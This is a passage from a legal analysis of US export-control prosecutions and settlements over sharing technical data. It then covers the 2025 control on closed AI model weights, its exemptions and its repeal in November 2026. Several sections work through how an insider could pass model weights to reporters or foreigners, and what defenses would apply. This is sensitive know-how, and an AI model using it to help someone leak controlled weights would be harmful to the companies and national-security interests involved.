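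Roth nevertheless proposed bringing in two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it. Roth did not think Dai needed to be kept away from the data, and the arrangement broke down. Dai eventually got the project's weekly reports. He also worked with the Force Stand, a test rig the company had built to take measurements from the actuators.

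As Dai neared the end of his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian. Sherman resisted again, so Roth turned to university administrators for support, and one sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but the research was in the public domain. Witherspoon looked into it and told him, by email and by phone, that the data was controlled. She knew he was about to lecture in China and warned him not to take anything from the second phase with him. Sherman got Roth to agree to this too.

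In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal to the Pentagon's advanced research agency that included weapons data from Boeing. Sherman had marked all but one of the proposal's pages as proprietary and export-controlled. Nobody opened the files on the laptop or the flash drive during the trip. But Roth also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

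A grand jury indicted Roth and Atmospheric, but neither student, in May 2008. In September a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defense articles or services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Atmospheric pleaded guilty, and so did Sherman, who had given Roth several of the warnings. Courthouse News described Roth's conviction as reportedly the first of its kind.

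### Why ignorance of the list did not help

On appeal, Roth first argued that the data did not concern a defense article, because the flight tests planned while he was on the project were to use commercially available aircraft, which are not on the Munitions List. The appeals court rejected this argument. It held that technical data includes information required for design and development, so ITAR applies at every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. The holding is broad, but it depended on the project's military goal. The prosecution was not about an earlier paper by Roth and Sherman on how plasma devices affect the flow of air.

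Roth's second argument was that the trial judge should have told the jury that it could convict him only if he knew the data and equipment were on the Munitions List. The judge had refused his request for that instruction. He instead told the jury that a conviction required Roth to have intentionally violated a legal duty that he knew he had, and that a mistake, negligence or "a good faith belief that the conduct was lawful" was not enough to convict.

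The Sixth Circuit upheld that instruction, relying on *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about a man who sold guns without a license. The Supreme Court held that Bryan had acted willfully if he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he had never heard of the licensing law. It had required more in only two kinds of cases. In *Cheek* (1991), it held that a man who sincerely believed his wages were not taxable income had not willfully evaded tax, even if his belief was unreasonable. In *Ratzlaf* (1994), it held that a gambler who split up a payment to avoid a bank's reporting rules could be convicted only if he knew that splitting it was illegal. The Supreme Court reasoned that those laws are so technical that ordinary people could break them while doing something that seems innocent.

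Roth argued that his case should be treated like Cheek's. The appeals judges thought it was more like Bryan's, because exporting military data requires education and unusual access to weapons programs, and people are unlikely to do it innocently. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Roth knew his actions were unlawful, but not that he knew which category of the Munitions List covered drone components, or even that the list existed.

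The judges also refused him a separate instruction that ignorance of the law is a defense. They thought the sentence about good faith already covered the legally correct part of that defense. Roth could still argue that he honestly believed Witherspoon was wrong and the research was public. But it was hard to persuade a jury of this, because he had signed a document saying the work was controlled and had taken the data to China after agreeing to leave it at home.

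Roth said he had never opened the proposal on his laptop and could not have known what was in it, but the court found enough circumstantial evidence that he did know. The proposal built on the same technology as the Air Force project, and he knew that both that technology and the Boeing data were controlled. It also did not matter that no one in China had read the file, because carrying technical data out of the country counts as exporting it. A deemed export inside the United States, by contrast, requires that the foreigner actually learn something.

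Roth asked the Supreme Court to decide whether he could be convicted without knowing that the technology was on the Munitions List. The Court declined to hear the case, which Export Law Blog said more or less ended it for him.

### An engineer and his brother's luggage

Chi Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, a company in Anaheim, California, that made electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. On 28 October 2005, federal agents arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport as they were about to fly to Hong Kong. The agents searched their luggage and found a CD with three encrypted files that Mak had given his brother. One of the documents, which Mak had written, was about Quiet Electric Drive, a project to make ships and submarines quieter. The case also involved a second document by Mak, on solid-state power switches. Neither document was classified.

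Mak's case was partly about espionage. Besides conspiracy and two attempted exports, prosecutors charged him with acting as an agent of a foreign government and lying to a federal agent. A jury convicted him in May 2007, and the judge sentenced him to 293 months (more than 24 years). The maximum for an AECA offense was then ten years, so the judge could reach that total only by adding up the sentences on several counts. Mak's sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for an unlicensed disclosure alone, and Roth's four years is probably a better one.

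Mak mainly argued that the information was already public. His co-authors and other experts testified that the documents were not technical data. Prosecutors had interpreted the public-domain rule aggressively, treating it as only an exemption from control. Export Law Blog objected at the time that, under this interpretation, hundreds of universities could face prosecution for teaching ordinary science to Chinese graduate students.

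The trial judge told the jurors that they had to accept that the documents contained information required to design or build defense articles, whatever any witness had said. But they could convict only if the government proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain. The Ninth Circuit approved these instructions in *United States v. Mak* (2012). So at least in that circuit, which covers California, a defendant accused of sharing something that may already have been in a paper or a patent does not have to find the publication herself.

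Prosecutors met the burden partly by pointing out that the most relevant patent did not disclose the information in the Quiet Electric Drive document. They also had to show that Mak knew the document was controlled. He had received extensive training in export compliance. Four days before he tried to send the document to China, he had emailed a colleague a question about submarines for the same project, which undercut the suggestion that he thought the project was unrelated to submarines. The appeals judges said there was overwhelming evidence that he knew he was breaking the law.

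Mak also argued that the government had made his conduct a crime retroactively, because the State Department did not certify that the documents were technical data until eight to eleven months after his arrest. The court rejected this argument because the Munitions List covers items by category. Officials could not list every document in a category, and the certificates only confirmed that the list had covered these documents all along. An engineer can therefore commit the crime by exporting a file that no official has reviewed, if she knows that the export is unlawful.

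### Mak's First Amendment challenge

Mak also argued that the AECA and ITAR violated the First Amendment by imposing a prior restraint and covering too much speech. He had not raised this at trial, so the appeals judges looked only for a clear or obvious error, and they found none. They held that the rules were content-neutral because ITAR defines technical data by its function and the government was not trying to suppress a message, so they applied intermediate scrutiny.

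The court upheld the rules, saying that the government has an important interest in controlling the spread of military information and that ITAR does not cover published scholarship or general scientific principles. The willfulness requirement also met the Ninth Circuit's condition in *Edler* that an exporter must know or have reason to know of the prohibited use. Judge Betty Fletcher, one of the three judges who joined the opinion, had written the short-lived decision for Daniel Bernstein thirteen years earlier.

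This part of *Mak* is more open to attack than the rest. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about signs for church services, the Supreme Court said that a law may be content-based on its face even if officials don't intend to suppress a message. It added that a law defining speech by its function can be content-based in this way. The Court qualified that statement in 2022, but a defendant today can still make an argument from *Reed* that was not available to Mak.

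The Ninth Circuit relied on *United States v. Posey* (1989) as a case in which it had already upheld the AECA. But according to Export Law Blog, the trial court in *Posey* had thrown out the AECA charges over technical data because the data was public, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a restriction on public data under a different law, an anti-apartheid statute that has since lapsed.

Still, a defendant who handed unpublished submarine designs to a courier would probably lose under either test. Mak was plainly nothing like the engineer with visiting friends in the Justice Department's old advice, and his case offers little evidence of how a court would treat an ordinary conversation.

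### The riflescopes

Pulungan tried in 2007 to buy 100 Leupold riflescopes and send them to Indonesia by way of Saudi Arabia. He hid the destination because his clients had told him that the United States banned military exports to Indonesia, but that ban had ended in 2005. Prosecutors instead charged him with attempting to export defense articles without a license, because the Munitions List included riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to four years, the same as Roth.

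The list did not name the Leupold scope. An official from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls testified that the directorate considered the scope to be built to military specifications, but he would not say what the specifications were or how it had reached that view. Prosecutors did not produce the directorate's decision. The trial judge then told the jury to treat the question as settled, because the AECA bars courts from reviewing designations.

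In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook held that the bar on judicial review protects only what the government has put into a regulation. The regulation covered scopes made to military specifications, so Pulungan could not argue that such scopes should be left off the list. But the government had to prove as a matter of fact that the scope in his case was made to military specifications. Easterbrook wrote that if an unnamed official could decide that question by unstated criteria and keep the decision secret until a criminal trial, the result would be a form of secret law. He suggested that the regulation name the scopes the State Department had tested. If the specifications were secret, a judge could use the special procedures Congress has created for classified evidence.

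This conflicts with the 1996 ruling against Philip Karn, which extended the bar to decisions about particular items. It is also in tension with Mak's trial, where the jury had to accept half of the definition of technical data as proven. Mak had conceded that he could not challenge the department's determination, so his appeal did not test the point directly. *Roth* is closer to *Pulungan*, because the Sixth Circuit cited Easterbrook's opinion and considered for itself whether the drone data met the definition.

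Pulungan did not win on this ground, however. Easterbrook assumed that the scopes were defense articles and reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that Pulungan knew it. They had three pieces of evidence:

- Pulungan had printed a web page from a retailer that said it could not export the scope.
- He had lied to business associates about how many scopes he wanted and where they were going, and had offered $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700.
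- His emails and notes showed that he thought military exports to Indonesia were illegal.

Easterbrook wrote that the web page proved nothing because retailers refuse to ship abroad for many reasons. Amazon, for example, would not ship a certain chocolate bar outside the United States. The lies and the emails showed that Pulungan thought he was breaking the law, but the law he had in mind was an embargo that no longer existed. Intending to break one regulation does not count as intending to break another.

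Leupold had asked the State Department about the scope and learned in 2003 that it was controlled. Pulungan was an outsider, and no one suggested he had heard about the reply. An engineer at Leupold who had read it could not have used his defense. Most insiders at a technology company are closer to that engineer's position than to Pulungan's, because their employers tend to train them and label files.

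### What a defendant has to know

In *Pulungan*, the government conceded that "willfully" required it to prove that Pulungan knew the legal rules as well as the facts, and Easterbrook accepted the concession without deciding whether it was correct. The Seventh Circuit decided that question six years later in *United States v. Dobek* (2015). Ronald Dobek, an engineer, sold canopy seals for F-16 fighters to the Venezuelan air force after the State Department had revoked all licenses for munitions exports to Venezuela. The trial judge told the jury that a person acts willfully if he is aware of a duty not to export defense articles on the Munitions List and intentionally exports such articles.

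Judge Richard Posner thought this was wrong, because someone might know that he may not export anything on a certain list without knowing that a particular item is on it. He thought the jury should have had to find that Dobek knew the law forbade exporting those parts to that country. He added that the United States is the world's largest exporter of munitions, so a person may have no reason to suspect that a particular sale is forbidden. He does not seem to have shared the Sixth Circuit's view that people could hardly export such things innocently. But the evidence against Dobek was overwhelming. He had certified to his supplier that the seals were controlled under ITAR, and he had shipped them in a box labeled "base molding". The court upheld his conviction and his seven-year sentence.

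The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Burden* (2019) gives the most careful account of the standard. Pheerayuth Burden ran a freight business that sent American goods to Thailand, including five assault-rifle magazines and a mount for a grenade launcher. He falsified customs forms and hid gun parts among other goods. He said he did this to avoid Thai taxes and customs inspectors. There was also evidence that he thought he could legally ship real gun parts if his customers used them in toy guns.

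The trial judge had told the jury that Burden must have known that "the conduct" was unlawful. On appeal, Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the government that he did not need to know about the AECA, ITAR or the Munitions List. But she thought the jury might have convicted him because he knew he was cheating Thai customs. He had to know that the unlicensed export from the United States was unlawful, and she said the instructions at any retrial should make that clear. The court threw out the convictions on a separate ground, because the government had deported a key witness without first trying to secure his presence at trial.

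Most appeals courts now apply roughly this test. The D.C. Circuit counted the First, Second, Third, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that do not require knowledge of the Munitions List itself. The Eleventh calls its own standard stricter, but Pillard thought it was much the same in effect. The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view in *Dobek*, as did the Fifth in a 1981 case that required proof that the defendant knew he was exporting weapons on the list. In 1987 the Eighth Circuit also approved a jury instruction of that kind. Pillard discounted *Dobek* because, she said, it did not consider the Supreme Court's decisions on willfulness. That is a little unfair to Posner, who cited *Cheek* but not *Bryan*.

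The split is narrower than it looks. In the D.C. Circuit, Pillard required proof that the defendants knew they could not legally send those particular goods abroad without a license. In the Seventh Circuit, Posner required proof that Dobek knew he needed a license for the munitions he exported. Both courts require the defendant to have known that the law applied to the specific item, not just that export laws exist. The difference would matter in what must be rare cases, where someone knew that exporting a particular file was illegal but did not know it was a military item. That person could be guilty in most of the country but perhaps not in the Seventh Circuit.

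The looser phrase in *Roth*, that a defendant need only know "the underlying action is unlawful", could cause more trouble. An employee who copies her employer's files for a foreign friend probably knows she is breaking her confidentiality agreement. She may use a private phone and delete her messages because she is afraid of being fired. A prosecutor could present this as evidence of a guilty mind. Under *Burden*, that evidence would count only to the extent that it showed she knew the export was illegal, and her lawyer would want the judge to tell the jury so.

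Deliberate ignorance doesn't protect a defendant here any more than it does under the EAR's definition of knowledge. In *United States v. Henry* (2018), the Second Circuit approved a jury instruction on "conscious avoidance", a very similar idea, according to Justia's summary of the decision. A prosecutor could argue conscious avoidance against an engineer who suspects that a file is controlled and therefore doesn't open the compliance office's email.

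These cases were all brought under the AECA. ECRA also requires willfulness, and the Ninth Circuit applied *Bryan* in a 2010 prosecution under the emergency-powers law that then supplied the penalties for violating Commerce's rules. A defendant could still argue that commercial technology deserves the more protective approach of *Cheek*. The Sixth Circuit rejected that approach, reasoning that people do not export military data by accident. It is much more plausible that someone would discuss a commercial product with a colleague without thinking of it as an export.

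### When the company pays

Companies have settled a number of civil cases, where willfulness is not an issue, over information that reached their own foreign staff.

The case closest to an AI company's situation involves Intevac, a technology firm in Santa Clara, California. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) fined Intevac $115,000 for five violations, including the release of controlled manufacturing technology to a Russian engineer at the company's American site. Intevac had given him a login and password that let him view and print the files. In June 2007, the company had applied for a license to share the technology with him, and the releases happened while the application was pending. The Commerce Department granted the license that September.

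The Bureau of Industry and Security charged those three releases under the provision on acting with knowledge of a violation. A firm that applies for a license and then proceeds without one cannot easily claim that it did not know about the requirement. These facts might have supported an argument that the company acted willfully, but its settlement was civil.

The case of Microwave Engineering, a small Massachusetts firm, looks even more like Roth's. The firm employed a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa. According to GW Thompson Law, its export compliance officer warned that the employee could not take part in ITAR-covered projects, but management gave the employee technical data anyway. A customer's confidentiality agreement had identified everything about one of the projects as controlled. After discovering the violations, the firm waited nearly two years to tell the State Department.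 LexisNexis' *$100K Penalty in AECA, ITAR Violation Settlement* (2016) reports that the firm paid $100,000.

Roth also ignored a compliance officer and let a Chinese citizen see military data, and he went to prison. His trip to China probably explains some of the difference, since he took the files after promising not to. Microwave Engineering's decision to report itself may also explain some of it. The firm acknowledged that relevant staff had misunderstood what "foreign person" and "technical data" meant, which makes willfulness harder to prove.

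Larger companies pay more, mostly because they have more violations. According to the U.S. Department of State (2024), Precision Castparts, an Oregon manufacturer, settled 24 violations in which employees from Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru received technical data about tools and wax patterns used to cast blades for gas turbine engines. State suspended $1 million of the $3 million penalty to pay for better compliance (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *$3 million penalty remedial actions required for export violations*).

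Boeing settled 199 violations for $51 million the same year. Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024) reports that the company had to pay only $27 million, because the State Department suspended the rest on condition that Boeing spend it on compliance. In the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter*, 127 of the violations concern foreign employees and contractors. Most of them worked abroad, so sharing data with them was not a deemed export in the strict sense. Three employees in China downloaded controlled files from Boeing's digital library 25 times, including data on the F-22 fighter, and the government concluded that some of the downloads in China had harmed national security.

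Individual employees caused some of Boeing's violations. One forwarded an email with controlled documents about the new Air Force One to two colleagues in India. Another, a compliance specialist at a subsidiary, forged five export licenses, which the subsidiary used to ship parts to Portugal and Turkey. The U.S. Department of State charged Boeing for both. In all four settlements, the company paid the penalty, and neither the employee who shared the information nor the one who received it was a party to the settlement.

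That pattern has exceptions. Commerce can bring civil cases against individuals, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to David Rainville* shows. Rainville was a vice president of a Massachusetts engineering company, and the bureau charged him personally with one violation.

The settlements are also less reassuring for a leaker because the employees who shared the data were generally doing their jobs, so their employers had little reason to blame them. A company whose engineer has given files to an outsider against its wishes can present itself as the victim and has an incentive to go to the government first. According to McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014), the Justice Department then had a policy of not prosecuting companies that voluntarily and fully disclosed their violations, but the policy did not cover individuals.

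## The 2025 control on closed model weights and its repeal

Roth and Chi Mak shared data about weapons systems, which the Munitions List covered. A commercial language model is not a weapon, and until 2025 the Commerce Control List had no entry written for its weights. Commerce added one for closed model weights, ECCN 4E091, in the last week of the Biden administration. The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly governed how many advanced chips each country could buy.

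The entry stayed on the list for 22 months, and Commerce never enforced it. It still matters, partly because it was in force for most of that time and anyone who shared weights then may have broken it, and partly because a future administration that wants to control weights could reuse its text.

### Which models it covered

4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Parameters meant any values learned during training. The entry set no minimum quantity, so read literally it covered a single layer of a model, or a printout of a few hundred learned numbers, which is too few to run a model.

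Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs. Commerce counted those used for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, and for later stages such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data. In its notes to the entry, Commerce illustrated the count with a very simple network of N parameters. Running one piece of data forward through the network takes about 2N operations, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations.

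Large language models follow roughly the same formula, where each piece of data is a token, or fragment of a word. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

Commerce tried to prevent developers from staying under the limit by using a large model to teach a small one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it. Suppose a lab trained a small model with 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that training used unpublished text generated by the lab's own closed model, which had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train.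 The small model's total would be above 2.1 × 10^26, and 4E091 would cover it.

Commerce used the number of training operations to estimate a model's ability because research had found that more computation generally produces a better model. It accepted that better measures might be developed. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. It expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to threaten national security, for example by building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

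### Open models and weaker models

4E091 did not cover published weights. Commerce had decided that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small companies and independent safety researchers relied on open models, and Commerce knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exclusion also helped the department avoid most of the First Amendment disputes that had arisen over export controls on encryption code.

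The control also did not apply to an open model that a company had privately trained further, up to a limit. The regulation set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of a separate benchmark if that was higher. Commerce gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, the explanation that precedes a regulation in the Federal Register. Courts apply the regulation and generally use the preamble only to help interpret unclear text, so the higher figure was the law. But a company lawyer who read only the preamble could have wrongly told an engineer that she needed a license.

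The last exclusion was for closed models that the best open models had overtaken, and here the preamble and the regulation differed more seriously. Commerce wrote in the preamble that it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The regulation excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model, so it compared numbers of operations rather than the models' abilities.

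Suppose anyone could match the best open model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a company used 2 × 10^26 to train a worse closed model. Under the preamble, the company could export its weights freely, but under the regulation it needed a license because it had used more computation than the benchmark. The exclusion could only matter once the benchmark rose above 10^26, so a very capable open model trained with little computation might not have loosened the control at all. That seems to defeat the exclusion's purpose, since Commerce had argued that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

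To work out the benchmark, an exporter could rely on guidance from Commerce, or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and Commerce's AI Safety Institute if they had published one. It could also ask for a formal classification.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a license. Whether an exporter could get one or use an exception depended largely on a list of the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not on it.

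Commerce would presume denial of a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was based outside those places. Its reason was that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. Commerce wrote in the preamble that it would presume approval for listed destinations, though earlier in the preamble it had said it would presume denial for every application.

The rule created an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which allowed companies based in the listed places to receive exported weights without an individual license, including at their facilities in most other countries. An American developer could therefore keep its weights in its own data center in Brazil, but not in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The facility had to meet parts of the security guidelines that Commerce had written for approved data centers, even if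 it was in London or Tokyo.

Commerce also claimed jurisdiction over the weights of foreign models above the threshold if the developer had trained them on certain advanced chips subject to the EAR. A French lab that trained such a model in Paris would have needed an American license to send the weights to a company in Singapore, even if no American was involved in the transfer. Commerce reasoned that training at that scale required advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

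A cloud company that trained a model for the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company and handed over the weights inside the United States was not exporting them to India. But Commerce warned that the subsidiary might well send the weights to its parent, and that the cloud company could then be liable for aiding a violation. Commerce told cloud companies to ask such customers what they planned to do with the weights.

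### What it left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled weights because it thought they were the hardest part of a model to replace. Many developers publish their models' basic architecture and supporting code, and rivals can often reverse-engineer the details they leave out. But producing the weights of an advanced model takes months of training on thousands of advanced chips, which the United States was already trying to keep from China. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to build a biological weapon.

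4E091 therefore did not cover architecture, code or training methods. The omission of training methods is harder to defend than the other two. Commerce pointed to "proprietary algorithmic advances" to explain why open models lagged behind closed ones, since these advances let closed developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. A lab's researchers know these advances and could explain them to a rival, which would then need fewer chips to catch up.

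Other entries on the list did not fill this gap. ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing certain listed computers and software, but Commerce had classified weights as technology rather than software, so the entry did not cover the know-how for producing them. An engineer could have told a Chinese colleague how her company trained its best model without violating 4E091 or 4E001. She might still have needed a license if her explanation revealed something else on the list, such as the design of an advanced chip.

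The same is true of most of what insiders tell reporters. Test results, internal emails about safety, descriptions of a model's dangerous abilities and transcripts of its answers are not learned parameters. A reporter investigating whether a company ignored a warning would have little use for the model's weights.

The control also did not cover using a model through a website or a programming interface, because the user receives the model's answers but never its weights. Commerce wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on such access. This matched its position on ordinary software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes several advisory opinions in which Commerce had said that a company could let foreigners use software on its American servers without exporting it, provided that they could not download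 it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce claimed much more power over model access.

### The employee exemption

Because Commerce classified weights as technology, giving them to a foreigner inside the United States was a deemed export. The exclusion for object code did not cover weights, since it applies only to software. Without an exemption, AI companies would have needed licenses for many of their own researchers.

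The exemption, in section 742.6(a)(13), lifted the license requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of entities that were based, or had their ultimate parent, in one of the listed places. In the preamble, Commerce described it more loosely, as covering "persons employed by" such entities. The regulation took its definition of a permanent regular employee from section 734.20, which covers people employed for at least a year. It also covers contractors who work for the company full time, exclusively and long term, under its direction, and who have signed a nondisclosure certification. A student on a three-month internship at a lab would fit the preamble's wording but not this definition.

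A lab employee in San Francisco could give the weights to an Indian colleague with a permanent job there without a license under this provision, because the lab was based in the United States, which was on the list. The same was true for a Chinese colleague, because the exemption depended on the employer's home country, not the employee's. The exemption did not cover a separate anti-terrorism control on the weights, which applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so the lab might still have needed a license for an Iranian.

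The exemption applied only while the Indian engineer was in the United States. If he had copied the weights onto a laptop and flown to Bangalore, that would have been an ordinary export to India. The exception for American companies' foreign facilities required the weights to be kept somewhere that met the security guidelines, and a laptop in a private house would not have met them.

Suppose a lab employee in New York gives the weights to a British citizen who works in the city as a staff reporter for a London newspaper. Read literally, the exemption would have covered her, because she is a permanent employee of an entity based in Britain, which was on the list. It did not require her employer to be an AI company, to have made the model, or to have any right to the weights. On the same reading, it would also have covered a Chinese citizen on the newspaper's staff.

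Commerce surely did not mean to let insiders hand frontier models to newspapers. Prosecutors could argue that the exemption was for a company sharing weights with its own staff, citing section 734.20, which covers companies that already have permission to hold technology and want to share it with their foreign employees. But the weights rule used only a definition from that section, not its conditions. A court that found the text unclear would probably have to resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor.

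The reporter would have lost this protection as soon as she sent the files to her editors in London. That would have been an ordinary export, and her newspaper's servers probably did not meet security guidelines written for data centers. The source might also have been liable if he knew she would send them. And the exemption was no defense to other charges, such as theft of trade secrets.

The exemption did not cover freelance journalists who had no permanent employer. If an Indian citizen in New York sold articles to several magazines, giving her the weights was a deemed export to India that required a license. Giving them to a British freelancer also required a license, even though Britain was on the list. She could not easily have used the license exception either, because it was for entities and required secure storage. She might have counted as a contract employee if she worked for the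 London newspaper full time, exclusively and under its direction, but most freelancers don't work that way.

So a source could apparently give weights legally to a British reporter who had a staff job, but would commit a crime by giving them to one who did not. This distinction had no obvious connection to national security. A source who did not know about it would have had a good argument that he did not act willfully.

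### Non-enforcement and repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Commerce gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, including the license requirement for weights. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it had told officials not to enforce the rule, so the requirement was never binding at a time when Commerce intended to enforce it.

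Many people understood the announcement as a repeal. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) described it that way in the headline, while reporting that a replacement rule would come later. Commerce wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. The regulation, including 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

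In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog agency, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement.

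GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, accepted part of this. The planned repeal was not final, so Commerce did not yet have to submit it. But the decision not to enforce the rule against anyone was final and changed companies' obligations in practice, so Commerce should have submitted it. GAO distinguished this decision from the Education Department's decision to delay penalties for people who missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and would eventually face the penalties, whereas Commerce was acting as if its rule no longer existed.

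GAO also wrote that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. GAO did not discuss whether anyone could be prosecuted for violating the rule in the meantime, and its opinions do not bind courts.

Commerce completed the repeal on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the rule removed 4E091 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce kept a license exception for chip manufacturing, and its controls on certain foreign-made chips still apply worldwide.

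The administration never gave a detailed public case against controlling weights. In May 2025 it called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", said that the rule would have badly hurt industry, and argued that dropping it would keep the United States ahead in AI. Commerce later told GAO that its decision not to enforce the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". Nvidia opposed the rule, and Morrison Foerster mention protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The chip limits would have cost Nvidia sales and restricted what many friendly countries could buy, so they probably account for most of the opposition. When the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new rule, it discussed chips and servers and did not mention weights. ("Super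 Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

Commerce may have repealed the weights control only because it was part of the larger rule. There were reasonable objections to the control, including that its threshold was crude and that it didn't cover training methods, but Commerce could have fixed some of these problems without repealing it. The original argument for the control, that a stolen copy can never be recovered, is as strong as it was in January 2025.

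With 4E091 gone, closed commercial weights are generally regulated as they were before 2025. They can still be subject to the EAR, but most exports need no license unless a control outside the Commerce Control List applies, such as an embargo or an is-informed letter.

### Can prosecutors still charge anyone?

Nobody had to comply with the weights control before 15 May 2025, and it ended on 19 November 2026. In a hypothetical case, an engineer sent controlled weights to a company in India without a license between those dates.

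The repeal would not automatically protect him. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the government had charged an arms company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia in violation of an embargo. President Roosevelt had lifted the embargo before the indictment, but the Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead, holding that lifting the embargo did not excuse offenses committed while it was in force. ECRA also remains in force. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so a prosecutor could bring a case over conduct in the last few days of the control as late as November 2031.

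A policy of non-enforcement also doesn't forgive violations. Congress has for years barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that some defendants could use this ban to halt their prosecutions, but warned that Congress could restore the money and the government could then prosecute people for what they had done while the ban was in force. Commerce's promise was weaker than the spending ban because it was an instruction to Commerce's own enforcement staff, and Justice Department prosecutors bring criminal export cases.

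The engineer's best defense would be that he did not act willfully. He could show the jury the May 2025 announcement and the headlines about it, and say that he believed the rule was gone. If he sincerely believed this, he did not know that his conduct was unlawful and should be acquitted under the test in *Bryan* and *Burden*, even if he had not understood the difference between announcing a repeal and completing one.

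His position would be somewhat worse if he sent the weights after May 2026 and had read GAO's decision, which stated that the rule was still in effect. He could still point out that GAO also said the rule's rights and obligations "no longer function in practice".

He might also have a defense based on fairness. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river should have been able to argue that the government's regulations had misled it about what the law prohibited. Prosecutors would reply that Commerce had promised not to enforce the rule but had never said exporting weights was legal. That reply is fair given the word "initiated" in the PDF, but weaker given the website's statement that Commerce had announced a rescission.

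The errors in the rule would help him too. Besides the inconsistencies over retraining and weaker models, Commerce cited the wrong paragraph in the preamble when it explained its policy of refusing licenses. A defendant whose case depended on one of these points could argue that even the department had trouble getting its own rule right.

A civil case would be easier in one way, since Commerce would not have to prove willfulness. But Commerce would be seeking a penalty under a rule that it publicly declined to enforce and has since described as never enforced. A later administration might try this, though a judge might well find that the engineer had no fair warning.

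The most plausible criminal case would be against someone who plainly knew that the requirement still applied. If the company's export lawyer had told the engineer in writing that 4E091 was still law, and the engineer then used a false name to send the weights to a Chinese competitor, a jury could find that he acted willfully. But prosecutors would probably rather charge him with stealing trade secrets, because then they would not have to explain why he should go to prison for breaking a rule that the government had told its own officials to ignore.

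## The June 2026 Commerce letter barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

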